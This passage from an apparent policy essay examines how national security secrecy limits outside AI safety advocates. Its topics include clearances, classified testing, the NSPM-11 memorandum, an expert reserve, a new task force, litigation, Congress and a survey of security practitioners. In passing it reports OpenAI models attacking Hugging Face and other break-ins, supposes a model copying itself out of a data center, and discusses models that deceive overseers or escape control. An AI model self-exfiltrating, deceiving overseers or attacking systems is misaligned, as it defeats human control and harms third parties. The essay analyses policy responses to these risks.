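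A later government could also reverse the loss of advisers more easily than the loss of test results. A president could invite the old advisers back within weeks. The test results would stay classified until an official with the authority to release them decided to do so, and officials are rarely punished for keeping information classified too long.

Anthropic's exclusion from defense work falls in between. Judge Lin found that officials had used a supply chain law to retaliate against the company for its speech. If she was right, Anthropic lost the work because of a political quarrel, and officials' use of a security power made the loss much more damaging. No public evidence connects Sacks's complaint to Hegseth's decision four months later.

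### How security rules narrow access

Security clearances are the first barrier. Researchers can apply for one only if a government agency or cleared contractor sponsors them for a particular job. Investigators then examine their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, which can take many months. Even a cleared person may see only the material that the job requires. Clearances are also normally limited to US citizens, which rules out Bengio, who is Canadian, and many other researchers in an international field.

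The government can also revoke a clearance. Robert Oppenheimer lost his in 1954, after hearings that examined his opposition to a crash program for the hydrogen bomb as well as his past communist associations. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had contradicted him about the 2020 election, and suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. Krebs left the company within days. He is not an AI safety advocate, but his case would give a cleared adviser at any research institute reason to consider how criticizing the president might affect colleagues' clearances.

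Classified meetings also limit advocates' ability to respond to what officials tell senators. In July 2023, two months before Schumer's forums began, officials including the Director of National Intelligence and the deputy defense secretary gave senators their first classified briefing on AI. An outside scientist who hears that a senator came away reassured cannot ask what reassured him. Officials have real secrets to protect in such meetings, such as how they learned that a foreign agency had stolen a model. But the NSA has not even named the companies in its testing program, as DiMolfetta reported in August, so advocates don't know which labs to ask about the tests.

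Advocates who obtain a clearance for the most sensitive intelligence must also submit related writing for government review for the rest of their lives. The physicist Hans Bethe faced an early form of this review in 1950, when he wrote an article on the hydrogen bomb for Scientific American. The Atomic Energy Commission demanded cuts and had 3,000 printed copies burned, although Bethe maintained that the article's technical facts were already public. An AI researcher who joins a classified test may learn whether a model deceives its overseers and then be unable to tell anyone outside, though joining could still be worthwhile if the people inside listen.

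The White House memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, similarly limits publication of the standard test methods for military and intelligence AI. Agencies are to publish them only "where appropriate" after a White House review.

### When companies become the main experts

With outsiders shut out, officials depend more on the labs. Biden's 2024 memorandum, reproduced by AGORA, called for partnership with "industry, civil society, and academia". NSPM-11 commits to working closely with the private sector and academia but omits civil society. It directs security agencies to offer willing companies threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, and help vetting staff. The contracts released in 2026 also provide for the Pentagon and its suppliers to exchange information. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the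 White House announced the accord in September, the vice president spoke of working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

Cooperation of this kind can reduce catastrophic risk in ways that no campaign group could. Since early 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains the American nuclear arsenal, to test whether its models reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. Only people who know the secrets can judge whether a model has come close to revealing one. In August 2025 the company said the partnership had produced a filter that distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests.

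But companies also control much of what officials and the public learn. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google agreed to report publicly on what its systems could do. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro the next year but published a short description of the model three weeks late and a fuller safety evaluation more than a month after release. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes AI risk as "a public problem in private hands". It cites Google's delay as evidence that voluntary promises weaken as competition grows.

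The labs' own employees are a partial check. In August 2026, more than a thousand researchers and engineers at frontier companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. These employees know the models better than most officials do, and they need no clearance to describe their general fears. But they need protection to go into detail, because confidentiality agreements and fear of dismissal can keep them quiet. Egan and colleagues want Congress to pass stronger protections for AI whistleblowers.

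### A reserve of outside experts

NSPM-11 could give a few outsiders a way past these barriers. It orders the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal hiring policy, to begin setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people from outside government who would help with AI security problems "as needed". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls them top experts. The reserve resembles the military reserve, whose members keep their civilian jobs until the government calls them up.

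A reserve of alignment researchers vetted in advance could be very useful for handling catastrophic risk. If a lab reported that a model had copied itself out of its data center, the government would want these researchers within hours and could not wait months for their clearances. Regular exercises would also let officials and researchers get to know one another before an emergency.

Much depends on whom OPM chooses. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the reserve to draw on private-sector talent. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, had already started Tech Force, a two-year program that partners with companies including OpenAI and Meta to bring software engineers into government, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A similar reserve would bring in skilled people but mostly add to the companies' influence. The memorandum has no places for academics or nonprofit researchers, no rule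 for an expert whose employer built the failed model, and no provision on whether members may later publish what they learn.

The memorandum required OPM only to "initiate efforts" by October 3, so an internal planning meeting might have satisfied that requirement. As far as the public record shows, OPM had named no members and opened no applications by early December.

### The Super Intelligence Force

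On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission are to lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The commission is a civilian agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. The task force has 120 days, until early 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

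Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This is the clearest invitation to civil society in any of the administration's security measures on AI. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that by October 16 the task force had begun work and told the labs to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

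An intelligence chief who asks labs about misbehaving models is dealing with loss of control, so the task force could become a case of absorption. For advocates, however, consultation offers much less than the AI Safety Institute once did. A public interest group can tell Clayton its concerns but has no right to see the incident reports. The task force's report will be a fair test of the consultation, because readers can check whether it addresses any argument that the companies did not also make.

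### Courts and freedom of information requests

People who are not parties to a lawsuit may ask, without being invited, to file an amicus brief, a written argument meant to help the judge. Several groups did so in the Anthropic case. The thirty-eight AI workers who told Judge Lin that the designation discouraged debate about risk came largely from Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google, and included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Microsoft and a group of retired military leaders also supported Anthropic.

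Support from competitors' employees and former commanders is more credible than praise from Anthropic's friends, because neither group obviously gained from an Anthropic victory. Microsoft, which supplies the Pentagon and sells Anthropic's models, had more at stake. It is hard to tell how much the briefs influenced the result. Lin relied mainly on what Hegseth and other officials had written and said, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on the other designation. Courts also rule only on the dispute in front of them, so no brief in this case could have obtained an order to test models for loss of control.

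Freedom of information law lets outsiders obtain government documents, but it doesn't require officials to hear their views. Anyone may request a federal record and can sue an agency that refuses or delays. The law lets agencies withhold properly classified information and companies' confidential business information, which together cover much of what advocates want. In a suit over the Pentagon contracts, The Intercept and its partner, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that uses the law to reduce risks from new technology, revealed that the Pentagon had asked for models that rarely refuse requests. The section on oversight was blacked out, and the documents came out months after the Pentagon and its contractors had signed them, too late for outsiders to comment on the terms.

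### Congress

Members of Congress can connect advocates with the agencies because they can question officials in secret and then argue about policy in public. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Within about two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, coalitions of advocacy groups asked the White House and Congress for a federal investigation, a Republican and a Democrat on the House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI, and several state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. It helped that the incident was public and involved a private company. The coalitions would not have known about it if it had happened during a classified NSA test.

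The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon also led Senators Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand and a bipartisan group in the House to each introduce bills within a few months that would put limits like Anthropic's into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee backed a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons but left out Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. Outsiders can propose text for the annual defense bill, but they rarely learn why members cut it because the committee does most of its work on the bill behind closed doors.

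The advocacy group ARI, led by former congressman and Pentagon official Brad Carson, has taken this route. On the day Trump signed the memorandum, Carson praised its plans for testing and technical talent, while ARI urged lawmakers to strengthen the AI provisions of the next defense bill, according to Rocco. ARI had also criticized the Pentagon for neglecting to hire AI experts while it rolled out 100,000 AI agents. Praising an administration's goals and then asking Congress for more is ordinary lobbying, and ARI can cite the Pentagon's new committee on advanced AI as a result. The approach works best for requests that a defense committee already partly supports.

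### Restating catastrophe as a security problem

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025) makes the case for managing AI risk to an administration that distrusts the word "safety". The title responds to JD Vance's remark in Paris that too much regulation "would mean paralyzing one of the most promising technologies" in generations. Egan and colleagues accept his goal of American leadership and argue that preparation serves it, calling risk management a "prerequisite" for progress.

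The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody, but after it and Chernobyl, American regulators approved no new reactors for more than thirty years. The report argues that one serious AI incident could likewise frighten the public into demanding rules far stricter than the danger deserves. It contrasts this with aviation, where early airline executives wanted federal safety standards because passengers were afraid to fly. Critics of nuclear power would add that high construction costs also stopped new reactors, so the accidents may explain less than the report suggests.

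The report presents evidence of danger that any defense official would understand. On a test of practical virology, an OpenAI model from 2023 beat 43% of expert virologists, and one from 2025 beat 94%. In 2025, Microsoft researchers used AI tools to redesign toxins such as ricin so that DNA suppliers' screening software no longer recognized them. The report argues that the government has to deal with such dangers because companies lack both the incentive to do so and the secret information needed to judge them.

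Its nine main recommendations include making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and funding it properly, creating a national security working group on AI, and reporting regularly to Congress. It also recommends contingency plans for AI emergencies, exercises that include nonprofits, and US discussions about incident response with other countries, including adversaries.

A year later the government was doing some of these things. The Super Intelligence Force coordinates policy on AI risks, the labs have orders to report incidents, and Washington and Beijing have agreed on a channel for discussing them. The break-ins of summer 2026 were a more obvious cause than the report, and other groups had proposed similar measures, so the overlap doesn't show that the report caused any of this. Still, officials who have to act quickly can use a plan that is already written and fits their priorities.

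Egan and colleagues' central recommendation, to build up CAISI, fared worst, because the administration gave the NSA the leading role instead. They had asked for a civilian center with strong links to the security agencies, but their argument supports giving the role to the NSA at least as well. Advocates who call a danger a national security matter can expect officials to reply that security agencies should handle it, in secret.

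Some concerns also get left out when advocates put their case in national security terms. The report lists loss of control among the dangers and quotes Sam Altman's 2015 warning about "the continued existence of humanity", but its recommendations protect the United States and its lead in AI. None of the nine would limit what a lab may build or require anyone to stop training a dangerous model. The report recommends that officials plan compulsory testing, for use only if voluntary testing fails. Above all, an official persuaded that safety serves American leadership would have little reason to choose a halt that let China catch up, even if a halt were safest.

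Others reply that governments must be able to detect a danger before they can limit it. An agency with skilled testers, a reporting system and rehearsed emergency plans could use them against a model that resists control as well as against a bioterrorist. I think this is right about reporting and emergency plans but less convincing about testing, because tests for dangerous skills reveal little about loss of control.

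Some advocates have refused to recast their concerns in national security terms. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organized a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Its argument concerns humanity as a whole, yet its signers included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser. So advocates can sometimes win over people from the security world without reframing their argument, although a retired official risks much less by signing a statement than a serving one would by supporting a ban.

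### A survey of national security practitioners

FLI also funded a survey of 111 national security practitioners and worked on it with the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that IST invited 350 people through its professional networks and participants' suggestions. Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, each respondent answered more than 70 questions on subjects from cyberattacks to superintelligence, and could receive $150. Sixteen answered in an interview and the rest online.

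Eighty-seven percent of the respondents worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Nearly half of these had been at the Pentagon, and about a fifth in the intelligence agencies. The respondents were unusually interested in AI, since 85% dealt with its risks and opportunities in their jobs.

| Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Full survey | Median 33%, with the middle half of answers between 15% and 75% |
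| How likely is an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | Full survey | 26% of respondents put it at 10% or higher |
| Is that risk above the level society should accept? | 56 people who gave figures for both | 45% put it above their limit, 16% in the same range and 39% below |
| Could operators regain control of an AI system that went beyond its task in cyberspace? | Cybersecurity section, 42 people | 48% said it depends entirely on implementation, and nobody was highly confident |
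| What are the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats? | Full survey | Speed of response (59%), laws and regulations (48%), public-private coordination (38%) |

The 33% figure is the middle estimate of the scenario's probability. The Institute for Security and Technology's summary page, *AI and the Future of National Security*, misstates it as "33% expected that scenario to occur", which would mean that a third of respondents thought it would happen. It is also unclear what respondents had in mind. Most put the chance of a mass-casualty catastrophe well below the chance of losing control, so some may have been thinking of limited incidents. They answered before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer's break-ins, so those events did not raise the estimates.

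IST's most prominent finding is that 61% of the 56 people who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. That is about 34 people, less than a third of the sample. In its discussion, IST goes further and says that most believe the risk already exceeds their limit, but only 45% of the 56 put the risk above it. Of those asked where the limit should be, 24% said they were too uncertain to set one.

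On policy readiness, the report's multiple-choice answers are better evidence than its summary. The summary says respondents "were clear" that the government has no mechanism for acting on a sign of lost control, but that claim comes from optional written comments, and the detailed findings attribute the concern about loss of control to "a smaller but insistent group". In the multiple-choice answers, more than half of all respondents chose speed of response as one of the biggest gaps. One respondent wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Others complained that the government had "no independent capacity for evaluation" and relied on the companies' claims, a dependence that secrecy tends to deepen.

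Asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% of respondents wanted a balance, 32% leaned toward safety and 29% leaned toward speed. Almost all (96%) said a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Smaller majorities supported the limits at issue in Anthropic's dispute, with 56% wanting to ban lethal autonomy without human authorization and 52% wanting to ban the use of AI in mass surveillance. These were the two least popular bans the report lists, so Hegseth could expect some support among security professionals for rejecting them.

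FLI's role calls for some caution because it campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI and had an interest in alarming results. IST says its authors alone are responsible for the analysis, and it published the study's limitations and the numbers needed to check its headline claims. The sampling is a bigger problem than the funding. IST acknowledges that the people it knew, and those willing to spend up to 50 minutes on the subject, probably care more about AI risk than their colleagues. More than two-thirds of those it invited did not complete the survey, so their views are unknown.

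A sample of this kind can show that a considerable number of experienced people take loss of control seriously and disagree widely about how likely it is, but not what share of the national security community holds a given view. Those people matter to advocates looking for allies with access to classified information, but the 87% combines serving officials with former ones, who may have no more access to the NSA's results than anyone else. A random sample from a fixed list, such as the staff of the armed services and intelligence committees, would give much better evidence about the people now making the decisions.
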